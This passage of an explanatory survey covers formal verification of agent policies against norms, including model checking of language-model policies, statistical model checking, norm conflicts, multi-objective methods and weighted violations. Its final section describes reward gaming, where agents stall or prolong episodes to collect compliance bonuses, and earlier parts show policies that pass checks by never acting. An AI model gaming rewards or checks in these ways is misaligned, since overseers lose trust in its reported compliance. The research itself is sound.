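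Accuracy gives every state the same weight, but if all runs pass through one state and the policy takes a fatal action there, the probability of success is 0, however good the policy is elsewhere.

Even a policy with 100% accuracy may never reach its goal. Gross counts an action as optimal if the agent can take it, act optimally afterwards and still attain the best probability. By this definition, "wait" is optimal for the delivery robot in s, so a robot that always waits has an accuracy of 100% but never delivers anything.

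A network that satisfies one property can also fail another. When Storm checked the six transporter networks on three jobs instead of two, four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two failing networks went wrong after the second job, and the earlier property did not cover anything past that point.

These experiments are small. The largest model had 16,496 states, the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and each setting had only three runs. The experiments used only one fuel rule, and the language models' training data may have included the public PRISM files. Of the 24 networks, 23 met their requirement right after creation, so there is little evidence yet on how well the feedback repairs a bad policy. Even in a small sample, though, one network with 98.4% accuracy and probability 0 is enough to show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee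 a good policy.

### Language models that choose the actions

A language model can also be the policy. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use an encoder to turn each state into a prompt and a parser to extract an action from the model's answer, with a default action if that fails. The program builds the chain as before, prompting the model once for each new state. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer.

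Five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, were tested and compared with networks trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome in each environment.

| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
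| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's chain on Frozen Lake has only four states, although Mistral seems to beat the trained network there. The goal is six moves from the start, so the chain can't contain it. The numbers fit an agent that always tries to move up. The start is in the top row, where the border blocks that move, so the agent only slips left and right among four safe squares. Such a policy never violates the prohibition but can't reach the goal, like the delivery robot that waits forever.

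The zeros for the taxi have a similar weakness. The prompt told the language model to avoid running out of fuel and listed only the four directions, so a model that followed the prompt would never pick up a passenger. DeepSeek-R1's chain had just six states, and in two cases the parser found no valid action in the answer, so part of the behaviour that passed the check came from the default action.

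Gross and colleagues wanted to show that such checks are feasible, and they didn't tune the prompts. They say the main things to improve are slow answers, unreadable answers, and how the prompt describes the state. DeepSeek-R1 took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake, probably because it reasons at length before answering. The results don't carry over to larger or newer models, which would need their own checks.

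If the language model samples its answers, the chain grows very quickly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats every text that a model might write as a state. At each step, the method keeps only the most likely tokens (words or parts of words), stopping when their combined probability reaches 0.8 or there are 15 of them. For the next five tokens of one sentence, Mistral 7B still produced up to 260,351 states, and building and checking the chain took about seven hours.

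All but the most likely tokens lead to a final state where nothing further happens. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The computed probability that the text shows, say, a gender bias at some point is therefore only a lower bound, and the true probability may be much higher.

### Checking by simulation

Simulation avoids building the chain. A program runs the policy in the model many times and counts how many runs satisfy the property. Researchers call this statistical model checking. How many runs it takes depends on the error ε that the designer accepts and on the probability δ of a larger error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, give a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959. After k independent runs, the observed share is too high by ε or more with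 probability at most e^(−2kε²). The same holds for a share that is too low, so the two together have probability at most 2e^(−2kε²). This is no more than δ if

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so the same number of runs suffices for the delivery robot and for a model with a trillion states, although a single run may take longer in the larger model. This would be enough to show that "long", whose true probability is 0.875, meets the requirement of 0.85 but not the requirement of 0.9.

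Simulation needs little memory and works for policies that are too random or too complicated for an exact check. But reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

Rare violations are the hardest to detect by sampling runs. If a policy enters the ward once in 100,000 deliveries, the chance that 18,445 runs contain no such entry is about 83%. A single violation proves that the policy breaks an absolute ban, but no number of clean runs can prove that it complies. The exact check can prove compliance because it shows that r is not in the chain.

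Many tools calculate their margin of error with a standard interval based on the normal distribution. If no violation occurs in a series of runs, this interval has zero width, as if the violation probability were known to be exactly 0. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which achieves the stated confidence level whatever the true probability is. After 18,445 runs without a violation, its upper limit is still 0.0002.

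Properties without a deadline raise a further problem, since a simulated run has to end. A run that reaches g or b can stop there, but a robot that has waited a hundred times may still leave at the next step. Suppose it selects "short" with probability 0.001 and otherwise waits. If the program cuts each run off after 100 steps, the robot enters the ward in about 9.5% of runs, while the true probability of eventually entering it is 1. To stop safely, the program has to detect that a run has entered a set of states it can never leave. This requires some knowledge of the model, such as a lower limit on the transition probabilities. The program also has to store the states it has visited, which can use up the memory that simulation saves.

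Designers also tend to simulate many versions of a policy and keep the one with the best score. That score is probably too high, because picking the best score favors policies that had lucky runs. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) therefore evaluates the selected policy on fresh runs. Retesting one policy takes 18,445 runs. The alternative is to require higher confidence for every candidate. With a thousand candidates, δ becomes 0.00005 for each, and the formula requires about 53,000 runs per candidate, or 53 million in total.

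### What the verdict assumes about the model

Both methods take the transition probabilities from the model, so neither an exact computation nor a million simulated runs would reveal an error in them. Suppose the corridor really leads to a breakdown with probability 0.15, not 0.1 as in the model, and to the goal with 0.65, not 0.7. Then "long" delivers with probability 0.8125, below the required 0.85. Runs on the real robot would reveal this, but at ten minutes per delivery, 18,445 of them take 128 days without a break.

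The labels have to be right as well. If the model has no label for a side door into the ward, the check can't count entries through it. COOL-MC also allows a designer to train the policy in one environment and check it in a separately written PRISM model, without assuming any formal relation between the two. If the PRISM file contains a mistake, the result will be correct for that model but may not hold for the actual robot.

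The installed policy must also be the one the program queried. When a network selects an action that isn't available, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order, and the robot must do the same. For a language model, the result applies to only one combination of model, prompt, parser and seed, so rewording the prompt requires a new check. The methods described here also assume that the policy's choice depends only on the current state. A language model that keeps a record of the conversation violates this assumption unless the record is part of the state.

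A policy can also do well in the model for reasons that don't hold outside it. The sepsis policy achieves the highest possible survival probability in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. But Gross found that its decisions depend mostly on the earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition. Gross suspects that the policy has learned a shortcut that could fail for patients unlike those in the data.

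## Detecting conflicts between norms and goals

A trained policy may fail its check because the training went badly or because no policy can both follow the norms and reach the goal. To find out which, the designer goes back to the MDP, where all choices are still open, and compares a few maximal probabilities.

### Four findings and their tests

Let p be the required probability of reaching the goal. The tests use three numbers:

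- G is the highest probability of reaching the goal when no norms apply.
- K is the highest probability of keeping all the norms, whether or not the agent reaches the goal.
- C is the highest probability of reaching the goal among the policies that keep all the norms with probability 1.

For prohibitions and deadlines, a program finds C by deleting every action that might lead to a violation and running value iteration on the rest. If G is below p, the norms are not to blame. The delivery robot can't arrive with probability 0.96 under any rules, because G is 0.95. If G is at least p, a failure has one of four causes:

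| Finding | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clash of norms: no policy keeps them all | K < 1 | N1, N2 and a duty to leave s |
| Excluded goal: the agent can keep the norms, but then never arrives | K = 1 and C = 0 | N1 and N2 |
| Shortfall: the agent can arrive lawfully, but not often enough | K = 1 and 0 < C < p | N1 with p = 0.9 |
| Faulty policy: a compliant policy exists, but this one fails | K = 1 and C ≥ p | "short" under N1 with p = 0.85 |

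C is 0.875 under N1, which bans the robot from the ward, and 0.95 under N2, which bans it from the corridor. When both norms apply, C is 0, but K is 1 because the robot can wait. An excluded goal and a shortfall are both conflicts between norms and goals, and neither is a reason to retrain the policy unless the policy is also faulty.

N1 and N2 alone can't conflict, since a robot that waits in s satisfies any prohibition that concerns other places. Suppose a fire regulation, N4, requires the robot to leave s within five steps. "Long" satisfies N1 and N4, "short" satisfies N2 and N4, and "wait" satisfies N1 and N2, but no policy satisfies all three. Testing the norms in pairs would miss this conflict.

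K can also lie between 0 and 1. If the robot must leave s within five steps and never break down, its best policy is "short", which satisfies both norms with probability 0.95. The norms conflict if the hospital requires certainty, but not if it accepts one breakdown in twenty deliveries.

A conflict may arise only partway through a run. Suppose N1 applies and a further norm lets the robot use the corridor only once. C is 0.7 at the start, but with probability 0.2 the corridor sends the robot back to s, where no remaining route complies with the norms and C is 0. Value iteration computes a value for every state of the product MDP, so the designer can search the results for such states, where the robot still works but the norms prevent it from reaching the goal.

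### The definition in deontic logic

Logicians have a definition of conflict that does not mention probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz take it from the philosopher Lou Goble. Two things φ and ψ conflict if φ is obligatory, ψ is obligatory, and the two are not possible together:

O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

Here O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that". Goble (2009), in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'*, observes that such conflicts seem commonplace, yet they are impossible under standard deontic logic. In that logic, two conflicting duties together imply a duty to do the impossible. Since everything follows from a contradiction, everything then becomes obligatory, which logicians call normative explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the logic can't distinguish two conflicting duties from one duty to bring about a contradiction.

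The tests above avoid both problems because a model checker computes the maximal probability of each formula rather than deriving duties from other duties. A contradictory norm has a maximal probability of 0 on its own. N1, N2 and N4 each have a maximal probability of 1, and the maximal probability drops to 0 only when all three are combined.

Applying the definition to an MDP requires deciding what "possible" means. Let φ stand for the norms and ψ for reaching the goal. If "possible" means that some policy achieves φ ∧ ψ with positive probability, the formula describes an excluded goal but not a shortfall, because under N1 the robot *can* stay out of the ward and deliver. To cover a shortfall, "possible" has to mean "possible with the required probability", and whether there is a conflict then depends on p.

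### Finding the norms responsible

A hospital may have fifty rules, and learning that they jointly exclude the goal is of little help in revising them. The designer needs a smallest conflicting set, meaning a set of norms that causes the conflict but no longer does so once any one of them is dropped. A simple procedure finds one:

```
suspects := all norms
for each norm n
    compute C for the suspects without n
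        (count C as 0 if no policy keeps them all)
    if C is still below p
        remove n from suspects
return suspects
```

Suppose the robot is subject to N1, N2 and N3 (the duty to report before arriving), and p is 0.85. Removing N1 raises C to 0.95, and removing N2 raises it to 0.875. Both values exceed p, so both norms stay in the candidate set. Removing N3 leaves C at 0, so N3 is dropped. The smallest conflicting set is N1 and N2.

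With p = 0.9, dropping N2 leaves C at 0.875, which is below the requirement, so the program removes N2, then N3, and returns N1 alone. The norms responsible for the conflict can therefore change with how reliable the deliveries must be.

The procedure needs k checks for k norms. It works because a policy that complies with a set of norms also complies with every smaller set, so dropping a norm never lowers C. Once a check shows that a norm must be retained, removing others can't make it unnecessary. This reasoning fails if some norms override others, since dropping the stronger norm may bring the weaker one back into force. The formulas therefore have to include exceptions and priorities before the procedure starts.

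The procedure might not return the smallest conflicting set. Suppose that, besides N1 and N2, a curfew forbids the robot to leave s. If the procedure tries removing the curfew first, it leaves the curfew out, because N1 and N2 still exclude the goal, and returns N1 and N2. If it tries the curfew last, it removes N1 and N2 and returns only the curfew. Both results are correct, and the hospital has to change at least one norm in each set before the robot can deliver.

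Listing every smallest conflicting set can be infeasible even for a tiny model. Suppose a robot passes twenty doors in a row, which takes an MDP with 22 states. Each door it tries leads to the goal with probability 0.2, and each of twenty norms forbids one door. With eleven doors available, the robot reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 0.914, but with ten the probability is only about 0.893. If p is 0.9, any ten of the norms therefore form a smallest conflicting set, and there are 184,756 such sets. If the robot always needs about half of the doors, adding two doors nearly quadruples the number of sets.

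A designer who only wants to end the conflict can find one set, change a norm in it, and repeat the procedure until no conflict remains, without computing the full list.

### Several probability bounds at once

The norms so far have been absolute. If the hospital instead limits how often the robot may enter the ward, a policy has to meet two probability bounds at once.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska et al., 2008) shows how to decide whether a single policy can satisfy several LTL formulas, each with its own required probability. The algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and returns a suitable policy if there is one. It first turns the formulas into reachability goals on a product MDP, then solves a linear program. The variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The main constraint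 is that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, counting a start there as an entry.

For the robot, let S and L be the expected numbers of times that it takes "short" and "long" in s. It enters s once at the start, and on average 0.2 · L times from the corridor, so

S + L = 1 + 0.2 · L.

Waiting adds the same amount to both sides and drops out. (Policies that may wait forever only arrive less often, so the calculation can ignore them.) The robot enters the ward at most once, so the probability R of entering it equals S. The equation then gives L = 1.25 · (1 − R), and the probability of arriving is

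0.95 · R + 0.7 · 1.25 · (1 − R) = 0.875 + 0.075 · R.

To arrive with probability 0.9, the robot needs R to be at least 1/3. It would then go through the ward in at least a third of its deliveries to raise its arrival rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

Suppose the hospital requires the robot to arrive with probability at least 0.9 and to enter the ward with probability at most 0.4. R must then lie between 1/3 and 0.4. No deterministic policy has such an R, because it can only choose how many times to try the corridor before the ward. Its R is therefore 1, 0.2, 0.04 and so on, or 0 if it never enters the ward.

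A randomised policy does meet both bounds, and the linear program shows which. In each state, it picks each action with a probability proportional to that action's variable. For R = 1/3, S is 1/3 and L is 5/6, so every time the robot is in s, it should take "short" with probability

(1/3) / (1/3 + 5/6) = 2/7.

It then arrives with probability exactly 0.9. If the formulas concern infinite runs, a policy may need memory as well as randomness. Etessami and colleagues give an example that needs both, even though each formula only has to hold with some positive probability.

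### Weighted sums and the Pareto curve

Linear programs become slow on large models. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) replaces them with repeated runs of ordinary value iteration. Each run gives every objective a weight, finds a policy that maximises the weighted sum, and records the probability it achieves for each objective. The search ends when some mixture of the recorded policies meets all the bounds, or when the best weighted sum is below the one the bounds require, which means no policy can meet them all.

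The robot's two objectives are to arrive with probability at least 0.9 and to stay out of the ward with probability at least 0.6. With equal weights, the best policy is "long", which arrives with probability 0.875 and stays out with probability 1. Its arrival probability is too low, so the next round puts all the weight on arriving and finds "short", which arrives with probability 0.95 and stays out with probability 0. A mixture that uses "short" with probability 1/3 and "long" with probability 2/3 meets both bounds, so the program returns "true" after two rounds.

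If the robot may enter the ward with probability at most 0.3, it must stay out with probability at least 0.7. With a weight of 1 on the probability of arriving and 0.075 on the probability of staying out, "long" and "short" both score 0.95, and no policy scores more. Meeting both bounds requires a score of at least 0.9 + 0.075 · 0.7 = 0.9525, so no policy can meet them, even with randomness and memory.

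The same method can find the best value of one objective subject to bounds on the others. For a ward limit of 0.4, the highest probability of arriving is 0.875 + 0.075 · 0.4 = 0.905. The method can also trace the Pareto curve, which consists of all combinations where improving one objective would worsen another. For the robot, the curve is a straight line from "long" to "short". Before setting a limit, the hospital can use the curve to see how much that limit would lower the highest probability of arriving.

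Forejt and colleagues report that their method ran up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large. The number of rounds can grow exponentially in the worst case but was usually small. The full curve may be too long to compute. Etessami and colleagues construct models with two goals where the number of corners on the curve grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, but they also prove that a program can approximate the curve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

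Another option is to rank the objectives. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) first maximises one objective, such as the probability of staying safe, deletes the actions that would lower it, and then optimises a second objective using the remaining actions. This takes two calls to Storm or PRISM. One experiment applied the method to random layouts of the Frozen Lake task to find the fastest policy among those most likely to reach the target. On one layout, the policy that Storm returned for the first objective alone averaged about 149,000 steps in the runs that reached the target, while the two-stage method found a policy that was equally likely to reach the target and averaged 13. For the delivery robot, ranking N1 first gives the same probability as an absolute ban, 0.875.

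### Norms that only a coin toss can satisfy

Forejt and colleagues build their randomised policies from a single draw at the start. The delivery robot would choose "short" with probability 1/3 and "long" otherwise, then stick to its choice. This gives the same two probabilities as tossing a coin with probability 2/7 on every visit to s.

In either case, the robot crosses the ward on some trips and not on others, although nothing in the building differs between them. A nurse who meets it there can't tell whether it is complying, because the limit applies to the policy, not to any single trip, and only a record of many deliveries would show a breach. Such a limit is acceptable if the rule is meant to cap total exposure, for instance to noise or infection. It is a poor way to express a prohibition, which people expect to hold on each occasion or to have an exception they can name.

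If the hospital wants a reason for every entry into the ward, it can permit entry only after the robot has tried the corridor and had to turn back. The policy "long, then short" obeys this rule, entering the ward with probability 0.2 instead of 1/3 and arriving with probability 0.89. The rule would lower reliability by one percentage point, but a bystander could check whether the robot follows it.

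### Social laws

With several agents, a norm must also let the other agents reach their goals. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies this problem for robots that different people program independently. A social law restricts what every robot may do, so each programmer can rely on the other robots to obey it. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a law against all motion would prevent collisions but would be inappropriate, since no robot could reach its destination (in the terms used above, the law excludes the goal).

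They give two traffic laws for robots on a grid of n × n squares. Under the first, all robots move constantly along one winding route that passes through every square. They never collide, even if they can't sense one another, and each reaches any destination within a number of steps proportional to n². But a robot may have to tour the whole grid to get to a nearby square. The second law needs robots that can sense others one square away. It adds a coarser grid of one-way streets and rules for who goes first at junctions. Robots can then plan routes close to optimal and still never collide.

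Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that automatically finding such a law, given the agents' abilities and the goals they might have, is NP-complete in general. A program can verify a proposed law quickly, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz also identify conditions under which the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

Several laws may pass the test, and later work looked for ways to choose among them. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, prefer the law that imposes the fewest constraints, because it leaves agents the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change. Christelis (2011), in *Automated Norm Synthesis in Planning Environments*, generates norms without knowing what the agents want, so the norms must keep every previously achievable goal achievable. A rule to keep to one side of the road and a ban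 on driving both prevent collisions, but only the first can satisfy this condition.

### Social laws when outcomes are uncertain

These laws concern worlds without chance, where an agent either can or can't reach its goal. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that act at the same time and whose actions have random outcomes. The agents collect rewards instead of pursuing fixed goals, and an agent's utility is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

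Each agent plans alone, assuming that all the others follow a default policy, usually doing nothing. This turns its problem into an ordinary MDP. Let Eᵢ be the utility of agent i's best policy in this MDP. The environment is α-robust if every agent i still gets at least α · Eᵢ when all of them carry out these policies. By ignoring the others, an agent may lose up to 40% of the utility it planned for if α = 0.6, but nothing if α = 1.

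In a small example, two agents in opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid want to swap places, and each earns a reward of 1 on arrival. Alone, each has two equally good routes. If both pick routes through the same corner, they collide and earn nothing. A law that allows only clockwise movement sends them through different corners, so both arrive.

An agent may have many optimal policies, so the check has to cover the worst combination of them. It works in two stages:

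1. For each agent, solve the MDP in which it is alone, which gives Eᵢ and the list of optimal actions in each state.
2. For each agent i, build a second MDP in which a single controller picks the actions of all agents, always from their lists, and tries to make agent i's utility as low as possible. Call the result Fᵢ.

The highest α for which the environment is robust is the smallest ratio Fᵢ / Eᵢ. For n agents, the method solves 2n MDPs. When value iteration gives only approximate values, the program lists every action that might be optimal, which yields a lower bound on α. The method assumes that agents choose optimal actions even in states they should never reach.

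The delivery robot fits this scheme if it earns 1 on arrival. Under N1, E is then slightly less than 0.875, because later rewards are discounted. The robot is guaranteed to arrive with probability 0.85 among other robots if α · E is at least 0.85, which requires α to be a little over 0.97. The discount is necessary because without it "wait" would also be an optimal action, and in the worst case the robot would never leave s.

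Fernandez and colleagues tested the method with two agents on grids two squares wide and of varying length. Each step had a cost of 1 and a collision had a cost of 100. Their definition assumes positive rewards, and they say only that a similar one is possible for costs. When moves always succeeded, agents that stayed in separate lanes had an α of 1. Agents that had to switch to opposite corners had a low α, because each could change lanes at many points and the worst combination ended in a collision. A law that made them move clockwise and change lanes as late as possible restored α to 1. When moves could fail, no scenario was perfectly robust.

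A second experiment let agents move fast or slowly. Fast moves cost 1 but could go astray, while slow moves cost 2 and always succeeded. A law that required slow movement removed the randomness, but it was not always worthwhile. It helped agents that passed each other in opposite lanes when fast moves succeeded with probability 0.6 or 0.8. For agents that switched corners under the clockwise law, it reduced the guaranteed cost on short grids and increased it on long ones. Without the clockwise law, slow movement added cost without making corner switching more robust. Fernandez and colleagues therefore suggest a law under which agents slow down only when another agent is near.

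## Choosing among violations when not every norm can be kept

Sometimes an agent has to act before anyone can resolve a conflict between its norms. Under N1, N2 and N4, for example, the delivery robot must leave s but may enter neither the ward nor the corridor. The checks described so far do not help it choose which norm to break, because they select the policy with the highest probability of keeping every norm, and here that probability is 0 for all policies. A robot that crosses the ward once scores the same as one that tries the corridor, comes back and then crosses the ward.

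Kasenberg and Scheutz designed their method to break this tie. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines a norm conflict as this tie, a situation where the probability of obeying all norms at once is zero. The test for a clash of norms used above, K < 1, is broader. Breaking the tie requires some measure of how bad each violation is.

### Sanctions

The simplest measure of a violation is how much it harms the agent. In *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010) attach a reaction to each norm and build it into the MDP. After a violation, the reaction changes which actions the agent can take or how likely they are to succeed.

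The program makes a copy of the MDP for each norm that the agent considers breaking, and applies that norm's reaction to the copy. If violations are detected with probability P, the forbidden action leads into the copy with probability P, and otherwise the agent stays in the original model. For the other norms, the program deletes the actions that a prohibition forbids, or every action except the one that an obligation requires. An ordinary planning algorithm then finds the best policy for the combined model.

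The agent breaks a norm whenever doing so makes it more likely to reach its goal. Suppose only N1 applies, and staff who catch the delivery robot in the ward delay it so much that its probability of delivering falls from 0.95 to 0.5. "Short" then delivers with probability 0.95 − 0.45 · P, where P is the probability of being caught, and "long" with probability 0.875. The robot goes through the ward if P is below 1/6. If being caught only lowered its probability of delivering to 0.9, it would go through the ward even if it were certain to be caught.

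Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) developed the idea into the normative Markov decision process, which represents norms and sanctions explicitly. It is meant for agents about to sign electronic contracts, who can use it to compute a contract's expected utility and the risk that their policy will violate the terms. Their example is the aerospace aftermarket.

This approach predicts well what a self-interested agent will do. It's less suited to choosing the least bad violation, because a sanction reflects how the norm is enforced as well as how much it matters. If nobody watches the ward, the robot faces no sanction for entering, however much it disturbs the patients.

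### Weighted norms and violation cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz instead weight each norm by its importance. Their vacuum-cleaning robot has a weight of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people who are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting humans be injured.

The penalty for a violation depends on how many states we would have to remove from the run to make it comply. The run s, r, g, g, ... violates N1, but removing its second state gives s, g, g, ..., which complies. Only one state has to be removed, so the robot incurs the weight of N1 once.

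To compute this cost, the method gives the agent an extra choice. At every step, the agent picks an ordinary action and also decides for each norm whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the norm automaton reads the new state as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is, as though the step had not happened, and the agent pays the norm's weight. The violation cost of a run is

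Σₜ γᵗ · (total weight of the norms suspended at step t),

where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later violations count for less. It keeps the sum finite even if the agent suspends a norm forever.

Suppose N1 has weight 10, N2 has weight 1 and γ is 0.99. If the delivery robot goes through the ward at once, its violation cost is 0.99 · 10 = 9.9. If it tries the corridor and waits in s when sent back, its violation cost is 0.99, because it obeyed N4 by leaving once and waiting adds no further violation. If it tries the corridor and takes the ward when sent back, its expected violation cost is 0.99 + 0.2 · 0.99³ · 10, or about 2.93. The three policies no longer tie, and trying the corridor and then waiting has the lowest violation cost.

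For larger models, the method finds the cheapest policy as follows:

1. Build the product MDP with an automaton for each norm and the keep-or-suspend choices, and find its accepting end components. In these, the agent can stay forever while satisfying all the automata.
2. Run value iteration inside each accepting end component to find the lowest expected violation cost of staying there forever.
3. Run value iteration again on the whole product. The states in accepting end components start with the costs from step 2, and all others start with the highest possible cost, which is the sum of all weights divided by 1 − γ. States that cannot reach an accepting end component keep this value, so the agent avoids them.

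If the agent always chose the actions that violate the norms least inside an end component, it might skip a state that an automaton requires it to visit repeatedly. The agent therefore occasionally picks one of the component's actions at random. Kasenberg and Scheutz could avoid these random choices in all their test domains by searching for accepting end components a second time, using only the actions that violate the norms least.

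After each step, the agent also revises its earlier decisions to keep or suspend norms. It finds which decisions would have given the lowest total of past and expected future cost, then continues from the corresponding product state. It can do this because suspending a norm changes only how the agent tracks the norms, not its surroundings.

### The vacuum robot's decisions

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in a simulated two-room home, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It can't keep the rooms clean all the time, because a human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot suspends the norm now and then to recharge, which violates the norm less than running out of power and suspending it forever.

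The other three scenarios make the robot choose between norms:

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Waits | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass that damages the robot and injures the human | Vacuums it | 200 | Leave it for even one step | at least 5,001 |
| The same glass, but the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone | Warns the human and leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

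The cost of waiting for the puddle to dry is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99², because the floor is dirty for three steps. While it waits, the robot cleans up any messes in the other room. The figure of 5,001 is the sum of 1, for one step with a dirty floor, and 0.125 · 40,000, for the 0.125 probability that the human enters the room and gets hurt.

In the last scenario, the human is still on the phone with probability 0.8 when the robot arrives, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 · 0.99 · 0.8 = 3.96. The other 100, or 1 / (1 − 0.99), is the cost of suspending the cleaning norm forever.

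Most of the penalty in this scenario therefore depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the penalty for suspending the cleaning norm forever is 1,000, and the total for warning rises to about 1,004. The penalty for vacuuming is still 200, so the robot should now vacuum the glass and accept the damage. The decision changes at a γ of about 0.995, even though the weights and the situation stay the same. With γ = 0.99, a violation counts half as much if it happens 69 steps later, and the scenario gives no reason to discount at that rate.

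Discounting also rewards putting off a violation. Under N4, the delivery robot can lower the cost of entering the corridor from 0.99 to 0.95 by staying in s until the deadline. If we replace N4 with a duty to deliver at some point (F g), there is no deadline, and each further step in s lowers the cost of the coming violation by 1%. Value iteration therefore drives the cost in s towards 0 and selects "wait" every time, so the robot never delivers.

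Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. They note that a fixed time horizon would be similarly short-sighted, and that temporary violations would not matter at all if the measure were average cost per step. By that measure, the robot should vacuum the glass, because damage that happens once adds nothing to a long-run average. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a hybrid might work better.

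The weights are also hard to justify. Kasenberg describes an algorithm that estimates them from an agent's behaviour by finding weights under which the best policy resembles that behaviour. But the estimated weights copy the agent's priorities, including any bad ones. The method is also impractical for more than a few norms, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with their number.

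### Strict priorities

A strict ranking only requires the designer to order the norms by importance. As with the ranked objectives described earlier, the agent considers a lower-ranked norm only when choosing among the policies that are best for the norms above it. This is called a lexicographic ordering because it works like sorting words by their first letter, then by their second.

If the vacuum robot ranks its norms by weight, it warns the human about the glass whatever the discount factor, since warning avoids both injury and damage. But it would also leave the glass there for years to avoid minor damage, because no amount of violating a lower-ranked norm can outweigh violating a higher-ranked one.

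Strict rankings of norms work badly when every useful action carries some risk of violating the top norm. If "never break down" ranks above delivering, the delivery robot waits forever, because "short" leads to a breakdown with probability 0.05 and "long" with probability 0.125. It would still wait if each risk were one in a million. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, warn that an agent in such an environment may completely ignore its lower-ranked norms and its main task.

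Agents can also learn by trial and error to follow ranked objectives. Many learning agents store Q-values, where Q(x, a) estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state x and acts optimally afterwards. An agent with separate Q-values for each objective can use the ranking to choose an action in each state. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithms for such problems converge to lexicographically optimal policies. However, Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the methods they reviewed as heuristics without guarantees, partly because the Bellman equation does not apply to them, and report that agents sometimes failed to reach the goal.

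Norm-guided reinforcement learning uses separate Q-values to put compliance before the task. In Neufeld's version, described earlier, a theorem prover determines when to punish the agent. The method worked with several ways of combining the two objectives, whatever the size of the punishment. Under a strict ranking, the size should not matter. If entering the ward has a compliance value of −1 and the corridor has 0, multiplying the punishment by ten changes −1 to −10, but the corridor still ranks higher.

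### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow. A restraining bolt, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by using automata, whose transitions a program can look up in a table. The designer writes each requirement as a formula in a version of LTL for finite runs, and the agent earns a bonus whenever the formula is satisfied.

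This is a problem for conditional norms, because "if p, then q" is also true when p is false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the researchers who worked on the problem, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car would collect the bonus whenever there were no pedestrians, so it could earn more by making its trip last longer.

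Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show that in some cases no bonus is the right size. Their example is a small map for the travelling merchant, who earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for selling it at the market. The norm forbids taking wood from trees. The merchant starts in a dangerous area and has three options:

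- obey the norm and sell only ore
- break the norm and sell both ore and wood
- stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape from bandits, which never works, until the episode ends after 15 attempts with a penalty of 50 points

With a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give these values:

| Behaviour | Points from the task | Added if compliance earns r per step | Added if a violation costs r |
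|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.37 | 6.513r | 0 |
| Take the wood | 143.04 | 5.857r | −0.656r |
| Stall | −10.29 | 7.941r | 0 |

If the merchant earns a bonus r for complying with the norm, obeying is better than taking the wood only if r is above 103.14. But a merchant that stalls collects the bonus for longer, so obeying is better than stalling only if r is below 59.99. No r meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the main task.

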